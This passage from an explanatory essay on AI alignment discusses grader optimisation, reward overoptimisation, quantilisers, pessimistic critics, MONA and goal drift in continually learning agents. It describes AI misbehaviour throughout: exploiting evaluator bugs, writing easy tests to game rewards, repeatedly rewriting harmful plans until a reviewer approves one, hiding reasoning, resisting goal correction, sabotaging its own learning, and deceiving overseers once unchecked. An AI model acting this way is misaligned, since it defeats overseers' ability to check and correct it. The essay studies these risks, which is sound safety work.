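Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said that this code looked to him like an ordinary planner optimising the output of a grader. They eventually found that the two score plans differently. Turner's agent scores a plan by how many diamonds it would lead to, while a grader optimiser scores it by the rating it would receive. Turner's agent would therefore reject a plan to study the evaluator and trigger a software bug that makes its output infinite, because the plan produces no diamonds. An agent that scores plans by the evaluator's future output might carry it out. Shah agreed that the second agent was worse, but he attributed this to a badly designed grader, because a good one would give a low rating to any plan to search for the grader's errors.

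Shah's main reply was that instilled values can be wrong too. He asked why the mother would get the value-child and not an "almost-value-child", who values difficult work, signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. In the diamond example, developers might reward the agent for holding a picture of a diamond up to its camera because they mistook the picture for a real diamond. The agent could then come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its intelligence.

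Steven Byrnes similarly argued that if the programmer and the AI understand diamonds differently, what the AI considers a clever new way of making diamonds will look to the programmer like exploiting a loophole. In his view, the design seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. He thought Turner was really criticizing simple graders that developers never update and that must evaluate an enormous range of possible plans. After they talked further, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

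The alignment researcher Charles Foster defended Turner by arguing that a grader optimiser requires more to go right. Developers have to make the planner care about the grader's verdict and also build a grader that the planner can't exploit, whereas with an agent that has its own values, they only have to make it care about diamonds. Shah answered that both approaches depend on judging plans accurately. To instil the right value, developers must be able to tell a diamond from a picture of one during training, and that ability would take them a long way towards building a reliable grader. Foster accepted that it wasn't obvious which design was better, but still thought directly held values more promising.

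Experiments support Shah and Byrnes on this point. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun had no separate critic choosing their moves, but they still learned the wrong goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model as the critic. These methods still led to overoptimisation, and the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted the results when GPT-4's preferences stood in for true quality.

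Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these debates, doubted that agents with their own values are good at avoiding dangerous ideas. People hold their values directly and consider few plans, yet they regularly fall for cults and destructive ideologies, some of which began as sincere attempts to answer hard questions. A society of AIs that thought much more than people do might come across many more such ideas. Turner agreed that this happens and raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are in response, but he still saw a large difference between stumbling on an error and searching for the biggest one.

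Turner's argument is strongest against a planner that treats the critic's verdict as its goal. Developers can avoid building such a planner by having the critic score predicted events in the world, excluding its own future output. He is less convincing when he implies that directly held values remove the need for accurate judgement, because developers still need accurate judgement to instil those values. The argument also doesn't settle what happens when a planner searches very widely with no wish to fool the critic.

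### Which designs are most exposed

Byrnes's edited critic doesn't fit the definition of grader optimisation because it scores a plan's predicted consequences by the system's current values, much as Turner's code does. It is still subject to the optimizer's curse, and Turner warns that an exhaustive search would find things that activate an AI's concept of a diamond without being diamonds. The hypothetical system that preferred a video of someone saying "human flourishing" to running a clinic has this problem. It might never come across the video if it proposed a handful of ordinary plans each day, but it probably would if it searched through millions.

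The type of planner therefore matters as much as the critic. TD-MPC2's search moves towards high scores whether or not they are accurate. Chang and colleagues used this to explain why the search harmed MR.Q. LeCun's proposed planner would have the same weakness. A hand-coded reward adds another source of error if the rule is wrong, because the critic may learn the wrong rule accurately.

Choosing the best of a few answers with a reward model carries less risk, because the language model writes the answers without optimizing for the critic's score and the developers decide how many to compare. Training the language model against the reward model applies more optimization pressure. Turner's definition excludes such training because the trained model may not have a high score as its goal, but the experiments show that it can still learn to produce answers that the critic overrates.

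Herd's internal reviewer is even less exposed, as long as it only blocks plans. The planner is trying to complete a task, and a plan that passes gains nothing from a higher rating. The danger comes from repeated attempts. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the versions of a harmful plan, independently each time, a planner that keeps rewriting the plan will get one through within ten attempts about 65% of the time. Google's browser agent sends the critic's reasons back to the planner, which makes each new attempt better informed, but it can also hand control to the user after repeated failures. If developers rewarded the planner for getting approval, they would move closer to the design that Turner warns about.

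### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. In the example where one plan in 10,000 fools the critic, stopping at about 30 plans gave the best average result. But developers can calculate such a limit only if they know how common the worst errors are and how much harm they would do. Without a gold model to show where results peak, they would have to keep checking the chosen plans with something more reliable than the critic, such as careful human review.

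A common method in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the critic's score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Searching less also means missing some good plans. Wei Dai worried that an AI that limits its search would lose to a rival that doesn't, for example in economic competition. Turner replied that searching everything is wasteful, because the system must then spend effort guarding against the misleading plans its own search finds. He is probably right about exhaustive search. But a company that doubles its planner's search will usually get better results, at least until the planner starts finding the critic's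 mistakes, and the company may have no way of telling where that point is.

### Choosing at random from the good plans

A quantiliser chooses at random among the plans that score well. Suppose that one in 10,000 plans from some ordinary source fools the critic completely. A quantiliser that draws 10,000 plans from that source, ranks them by the critic's score and picks one at random from the top 100 has about a 1% chance of acting on a plan that fools the critic. A system that took the top-scoring plan would act on such a plan 63% of the time.

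In the bell-curve example, the randomly chosen plan has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best-scoring plan when nothing fools the critic. The developers give up nearly a third of the benefit to cut the risk by a factor of more than sixty.

Choosing from the top fraction q of plans makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. For the top 1%, that is at most 100 times. This limit holds even if the critic is wrong, but it is useful only if the source is safe. If the source is a planner that already aims for high scores, plans that fool the critic may be common before the quantiliser selects any. Turner asks where the source and the cut-off would come from, and whether any choice of them would give mostly good plans for a difficult goal. The risk also grows with repeated use. A system that took a 1% risk with each of 100 independent decisions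 would have about a 63% chance of acting on at least one plan that fools the critic.

### Pessimistic and multiple critics

Developers can also use several critics and distrust plans that the critics disagree about. Suppose three critics give one plan scores of 9, 8 and 2, and another plan 6, 6 and 5. The first plan has the higher average, 6.3 to 5.7, but a pessimistic rule that counts only the lowest score ranks the second plan higher, 5 to 2. The first plan's high scores may have come from errors that the third critic didn't share.

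Aouad and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which pessimism or combinations of critics reduced the harm from overoptimisation. They also cite a 2023 theoretical result showing that a policy trained on the ordinary estimate of reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the training data cover the right cases.

Using several critics helps less when they share blind spots, as language models from different companies often do. If half of the plans that fool one critic also fool the two others, adding those two only halves the risk. A planner that searches for high combined scores will also tend to find the errors that the critics share.

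Besides requiring extra computing, pessimism penalizes unfamiliar plans most, because critics disagree most about them. Some of these plans will be the new ideas people wanted a powerful planner to find. Turner doubts that adding critics can solve the original problem, since the planner is still searching for whatever gets past them.

### Approving one step at a time

The critic could instead judge single actions. A system with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans, but a critic that judges one step at a time has to compare only 100 options. Turner accepts that the problem is fairly mild when the set of possible actions is small. He thinks the problem would return if one action could be, for example, three paragraphs of English, because the possible actions would then include plenty of text that manipulates the critic.

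In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a training method of this kind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for any later reward it leads to, so a system can learn to set up a trick that earns reward several steps later. With MONA, each step earns credit only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The overseer looks ahead, but training never rewards a step for a later success that the overseer didn't foresee.

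In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA gave it much less incentive to do this, because the first step earned no extra reward for making the second step easier.

The method rules out good strategies along with bad ones. If an early move is useful for reasons the overseer can't see, the system won't learn to make it. A single step can also fool the overseer without being part of a longer plan. Someone has to judge every step, which takes more work than checking a final result and is hardest to do well when the planner knows much more than the overseer.

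## Whether the goal survives further learning

Even if developers give a critic a good goal and keep the planner from exploiting it, the goal could change later as the system keeps learning. Herd named this difficulty in *The alignment stability problem* (2023). He observed that researchers think a lot about giving an AI the right goals and less about whether it will keep them for years. The language models of the time didn't learn after their release, which made the problem easy to ignore. Herd expected people to build agents that do keep learning, because they would be more useful and exciting. He returned to the subject in June 2026 with a series of posts on continual learning.

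Even if the original edit was correct, a system can lose its goal in four ways: the concept behind the goal splits, value spreads to subgoals, the network's representations change, or the system starts to decide by reasoning about its goals.

### Concepts that split

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, the concept that developers give a high value, human flourishing, is only a loose bundle of associations. As the system learns more and the world changes, it will meet cases that fit some of the associations but not others, such as people who turn themselves into something more than human. The concept might split like this:

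1. When developers edit the critic, the system has a single concept for people who live well in human bodies. The critic gives it a value of 10.
2. Some people replace their ageing bodies with machines and are happier than ever. They match half of the concept, so the thought of them scores 5.
3. After enough of these cases, the world model predicts better with two concepts, "living well" and "human body".
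4. The value of 10 may stay with either concept, or the two may share it.

| Where the value ends up | Ordinary people living well | People living well in machine bodies | Human bodies in permanent sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on "living well" | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All on "human body" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half on each | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary people living well would score the same under all three outcomes, so developers who tested only such cases would notice no difference. But if all the value went to "human body", the system would have a reason to stop people from changing their bodies and no reason not to keep them asleep.

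Byrnes admits that his plan gives developers no control over this process. He writes that it would end up "hopefully somewhere good, but who knows?" He has considered making the system conservative, so that it avoids plans on which its associations disagree. But a system that learned to reject every unfamiliar plan might do nothing until a less careful competitor overtook it.

New facts, like new cases, can change a goal. One LessWrong commenter doubted that any goal could be fully stable in a system that never stops learning. The commenter said their own values might change dramatically if they saw convincing evidence that most of their beliefs were false and that the people they trusted had been manipulating them.

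### Value that spreads to subgoals

The system needs to store value for useful steps such as recharging its battery, but nothing in the algorithm marks those steps as only a means to an end. Byrnes noticed the same thing in himself when he got his first smartphone. At first he took it out of his pocket because he was thinking about checking Twitter. After a while the value had passed back to reaching into his pocket, and he did it without knowing why.

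His reassurance was that a subgoal gets less value than the goal it serves. In the earlier example, a running clinic had a value of 8 and recharging approached 7.2. But the order can reverse for a time if the goal loses value. Suppose the concept of flourishing splits and the clinic's value drops from 8 to 4. Recharging stays at 7.2 until the system learns from recharging again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, its value falls to 5.4, 4.5, 4.05 and then 3.8 over the next four recharges. If the system reflected on its priorities before the fourth, it would rank recharging above running the clinic.

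Byrnes has suggested keeping a record of where each value came from. A developer could then trace the value of reaching into the pocket back to Twitter, and the value of Twitter back to whatever innate drive made it appealing. The record wouldn't affect the system's choices, but it would help people find subgoals that no longer served a purpose. He was only brainstorming and didn't know whether it could work.

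### A critic that reads old representations

The critic receives numbers from the network and multiplies them by its weights. If further training changes how the network represents a concept, the same weights can produce a different score for the same thought.

Suppose the network passes two numbers to the critic, and flourishing raises only the first. Developers set the critic's weights to 10 and 0. The thought of running a clinic produces the numbers 0.8 and 0, so the critic gives it a score of 8. After more training, the network represents flourishing with both numbers equally, and the clinic produces 0.57 and 0.57. Its score drops to 5.7, although the system understands clinics as well as before. If the network later represented flourishing with only the second number, the clinic would score 0. The first number might by then represent something else, such as traffic, in which case the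 critic would give traffic jams a high score.

For a network with many numbers, the general rule is:

new score = old score × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the old and new directions that represent the concept, and the strength of the activity is assumed to stay the same. If each round of training turned the direction by 10 degrees, each time in an unrelated way, the clinic's score would fall from 8 to 6.9 after ten rounds and to 3.7 after fifty. If every turn went the same way, the score would reach 0 after nine rounds. The world model could become more accurate throughout, so checking its performance would not reveal the drop.

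Ordinary actor-critic systems cope with such changes because the critic keeps learning from reward while the network changes. An edited critic doesn't have this protection if no reward corresponds to human flourishing. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would even wear the edit away. Suppose flourishing continues from one step to the next and brings no reward. The rule then gives:

V ← V + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9V − V) = 0.95V

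A value of 8 would fall to 4.8 after ten steps and 0.6 after fifty. Developers would therefore have to exempt the edited value from learning, but a fixed value can become disconnected from its concept as the system's representations change. Byrnes told one reader that he had designed his scenario so that almost nothing would change the system's desires after the single edit.

Developers could instead write a reward function that keeps refreshing the value. This risks what Byrnes calls over-sculpting in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), because the system would learn to exploit the function's errors. They could also freeze the part of the network that the critic reads, but this would also stop the system's concepts from improving. The least bad option may be to locate the pattern again after each round of training and repeat the edit, as long as the system still allows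 it.

A separate model that reviews plans in words is much less exposed to changes from retraining the planner. Retraining changes the planner's internal numbers, but the reviewer reads text and its own weights stay the same. It may still fall behind if the planner learns about things the reviewer has never encountered.

Two experiments on trained agents suggest that further training doesn't always erase what an agent learned earlier. Brown and Young's maze agents usually kept the values they had learned first, even after training on a second object. The weight transplants in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* give less direct evidence. Weights from copies that had trained for another 50 million steps still worked in the original agent, so the copies' internal representations must have stayed fairly similar to the original's. But 50 million steps is only 5% of the agent's original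 training, and a system that learned for years might change much more.

In both experiments, the agents acted on trained policies rather than planning with a critic, and nobody held a critic fixed while the rest of the network changed. A direct test would be to edit the critic of a system like TD-MPC2, continue training its world model, and measure how long the planner keeps seeking the chosen object.

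### Reasoning that replaces the critic

In a long exchange with Byrnes, another reader argued that a critic could stay in place but stop mattering. The reader thought that a simple critic would be poor at judging difficult, abstract plans, and that a clever system would learn to rely on its own reasoning:

1. Before making a plan, the planner happens to ask "What are my goals here?" and answers "X". Plans made with X in mind turn out better than usual, so the critic learns to value asking the question.
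2. The world model starts to predict how well each plan would achieve X. Its predictions often catch problems that the critic's score missed.
3. The critic learns to give high scores to the plans that these predictions favour.
4. The critic now mostly passes on the world model's verdict. The goal that governs the system's choices is X, which is a belief about its goals and may differ from what developers put in the critic.

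The reader gave an example of how the two might differ. The thought of saving 1,000 lives doesn't feel a thousand times better than the thought of saving one, so the critic's score doesn't rise in proportion. Someone who calculates the expected benefit of each plan will treat saving 1,000 as a thousand times better, and may make very different choices from someone who goes by feeling.

Byrnes replied that X still has to get its appeal from the critic. He could define his "utility" as the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, but increasing it would seem pointless to him, so he wouldn't do it. In his view, the world model predicts what a plan would lead to, and the critic determines whether that is good or bad. The critic also keeps learning from reward. A woman who loves jazz but is depressed may put on a record, find she doesn't enjoy it, and learn not to bother while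 she is depressed. A way of thinking that stopped leading to reward would lose its value in the same way.

The reader accepted that last point and withdrew the suggestion that a critic might keep rewarding clever thinking whatever goal it served. But Byrnes's answer relies on steady reward to correct the critic, and his plan for editing the critic leaves out most of that correction. If such a system came to value "achieving my goals" and then misunderstood its goals, it might receive no later reward that would correct the mistake.

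### Would a system protect its own goal?

Byrnes thinks a system would at least not corrupt its goal on purpose, because its critic would use the system's current values to judge any plan for changing the system. So his moon-lover wouldn't choose to mistake a paper disc on the ceiling for the moon.

The reader who had brought up bodybuilders objected that this protects bad goals just as well. Suppose someone already thinks the paper disc is the moon, and you tell them they are wrong. If they believe you, they will have to protect a huge rock far beyond their reach, and they will probably do worse at that than at protecting the disc. They also judge your suggestion by values that count the disc as the moon, so it looks bad to them. The reader added that people under stress sometimes retreat from a demanding goal to an easier version of it.

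Byrnes didn't accept that every odd desire is a mistaken version of a better one. Someone who injects a substance to get huge, strange-looking arms may simply want arms like that. He was also more concerned with what an AI wants now than with what it might grow to want, because an AI that wants to wipe out humanity when it makes its plans could release plagues before it feels any regret. The reader worried less about this case, since a system with conflicting desires would work against itself and probably wouldn't become powerful until it had resolved them.

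A slightly wrong goal is a serious problem for Byrnes's plan, because a system that resists changes to its goal will resist them whether or not the goal is right. Developers may discover the error only after the system can defend the goal. Byrnes has noted that a system might sabotage its own learning process to keep its current values.

The argument also covers only changes that the system plans. A concept can split or a representation can drift without the system proposing a plan, which leaves the critic nothing to reject. A system that understood these risks might ask its developers to check on it regularly, but only if it expected their corrections to serve its present goal.

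Byrnes thinks a desire for some state of the world in the distant future gives an agent a reason to keep that desire, whereas a desire to be virtuous need not. An AI that wanted both to cure diseases and to be honest might therefore see a reason to preserve the first desire but not the second. This is one way desires about outcomes could eventually crowd out motives such as honesty and helpfulness, which *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists as a possible failure.

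Herd was also concerned that a system with several goals might end up with only one after enough reflection and self-modification. He thought Turner had made a strong case that an agent's dominant values would try to stop other values from displacing them. But he didn't think this would keep several goals in balance or prevent slow, subtle drift over years.

Herd took some hope from the fact that people usually keep their most important values even when they gain or lose a religion. They may do so only because their brains keep rewarding them, for example when they make someone happy, and because they don't live very long. A commenter pointed out that someone who has slept five hours instead of eight may stop wanting to help people. Herd didn't dispute this, and mentioned a friend who got divorced after treatment for sleep apnoea because both partners had been sad and angry people when they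 married and the friend no longer was.

### Language models that reason about their goals

By September 2025 Herd had become more pessimistic about the effect of reflection. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, he imagines a future language-model agent called SuperClaude that is helpful, honest and able to work on long tasks. When a user asks it to assess a product, it splits the work into subgoals, such as separating real reviews from fake ones, and after each one it reasons about what that subgoal was for. After the last one, it may reason about why it was following the user's request.

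Such an agent would naturally ask this question, because developers train it to check that it has understood its subgoals, and no sharp line separates a subgoal from a main goal. The agent's real goals are implicit in its weights, so neither the agent nor its developers know exactly what they are. Herd thinks it could reach many conclusions. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions. It might also decide that keeping people from harm means forcing them to be safe, or that "helpfulness" was only a habit of continuing whatever text came before.

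Training on long tasks discourages an agent from dropping its assignment, but Herd expects this to provide only limited protection. An agent that abandons a task during training fails it, and training then makes abandonment less likely. Once the agent stops abandoning its training tasks, this correction ends. The agent is then only as persistent as those tasks require, and it could still abandon a longer or stranger one. The training also teaches the agent to persist with whatever goal it currently has, whether or not a person chose it.

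People's goals may be better protected from change during learning than language models' goals are. A kind ten-year-old will probably become a kind adult, because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working as the child learns to reason. Herd says today's language models have no such mechanisms, so they can more easily reason their way to a new view of their goals. That is a reason to add a separate critic, provided that the system's reasoning doesn't come to replace the critic.

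Herd's internal reviewer could help by checking changes to an agent's goals and long-term memory before they take effect. Herd was quite optimistic about this in 2023, but he now expects such measures to delay dangerous reasoning, not prevent it indefinitely, because developers will cut corners and a capable agent could learn to hide some of its reasoning. Failing to stop such reasoning once could be enough to defeat these measures if the agent remembers its conclusion.

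Herd had also hoped that an agent would stabilise its own goals. Once it understood that a later change of goals could ruin its present plans, it would have a reason to decide on its priorities and fix them in place. He compares this to a liquid becoming solid. He now thinks a sensible agent would first make sure which goals really mattered most, which would start the examination he fears. The agent might then fix its new interpretation of its goals in place.

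### Evidence from language models

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested the effect of reasoning about goals. He considered 2024 work by Lucassen and colleagues the most relevant. They tested whether GPT-4-era models would sensibly move from a subgoal back to the larger goal it served, but not what the models would do when they reached the top-level goal.

Long conversations can change how models behave. Herd cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which conversations sometimes drifted into ecstatic exchanges about spiritual matters, which the company called a "bliss attractor". This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, even though the models had specific tasks or roles. Some versions of GPT-4o told users that they were conscious and wanted to survive. In mid-March 2025, a LessWrong moderator reported that 10 to 20 people a day were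 submitting articles inspired by conversations of this kind.

Herd also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals in a single long session, using leading questions. With a good deal of prompting, it produced many of the arguments in his article. It also came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Herd doesn't treat any of these observations as data. A model may be playing a part the conversation suggests.

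The bliss result shows that a model can stray from its assigned task in a long exchange, but not that it has reasoned its way to a new goal. None of these models had a separate critic choosing among their plans, so the observations can't show whether a critic would have kept them on their assigned tasks.

### Following instructions instead

Lucassen's *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) explains why it is hard to give an AI a goal that survives its own reflection. If developers give it human values and it protects them from change, those values have to be almost exactly right from the start. If developers want a corrigible system that accepts later changes, they may need a precise and fragile arrangement of preferences to stop it from reasoning its way out of corrigibility. Lucassen considers it more promising to build systems that don't reflect on their goals in this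 way, but Herd doubts that they will stay unreflective.

Herd has settled on a system whose central goal is to follow instructions. In a September 2024 update to his post on stability, he said this would solve the problem by keeping people in charge. They could watch for changes in the system's goals and correct them, so the first version of the goal wouldn't have to be perfect. They could also tell the system to help them keep it aligned as it became more capable.

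Herd prefers this to asking a system to act on its own model of what people want. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to cure cancer, and the AI replies that it could do so by painlessly eliminating the human population. The person says that people were supposed to survive, and the AI looks for another plan. An AI acting on a slightly wrong model of human values might not have checked first. Herd also thinks it is easier to work out what one person wants now than what all of humanity wants in the long run. A commenter replied that an AI with the right values would keep people involved anyway, to the extent that they wanted to be. Herd agreed, but he was concerned about an AI whose model of those values was wrong.

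Instruction-following is a sensible safeguard against gradual loss of the goal, since people could notice that a concept had split or a subgoal had taken over and tell the system to stop. It helps less if the instruction-following goal itself changes. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, gave Herd a list of goals that training for instruction-following might produce instead, including making the person who wrote an instruction believe the system had followed it. A system with that goal would behave well while people could check its work, and might deceive them once they couldn't.

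Choosing instruction-following also gives up protection against the people who issue the instructions. A system that puts obedience first would help whoever controlled it, even a dictator whom a system with good values of its own might refuse to help. Herd acknowledges that selfish people could use such systems to seize power, and that the approach offers no help once an AI has escaped human control. If several groups each had an AI that could improve itself, they would also compete with one another, which he calls a severe problem. He still assumes that developers will choose instruction-following, because it is easier to achieve than shared values and close to what they already aim for.
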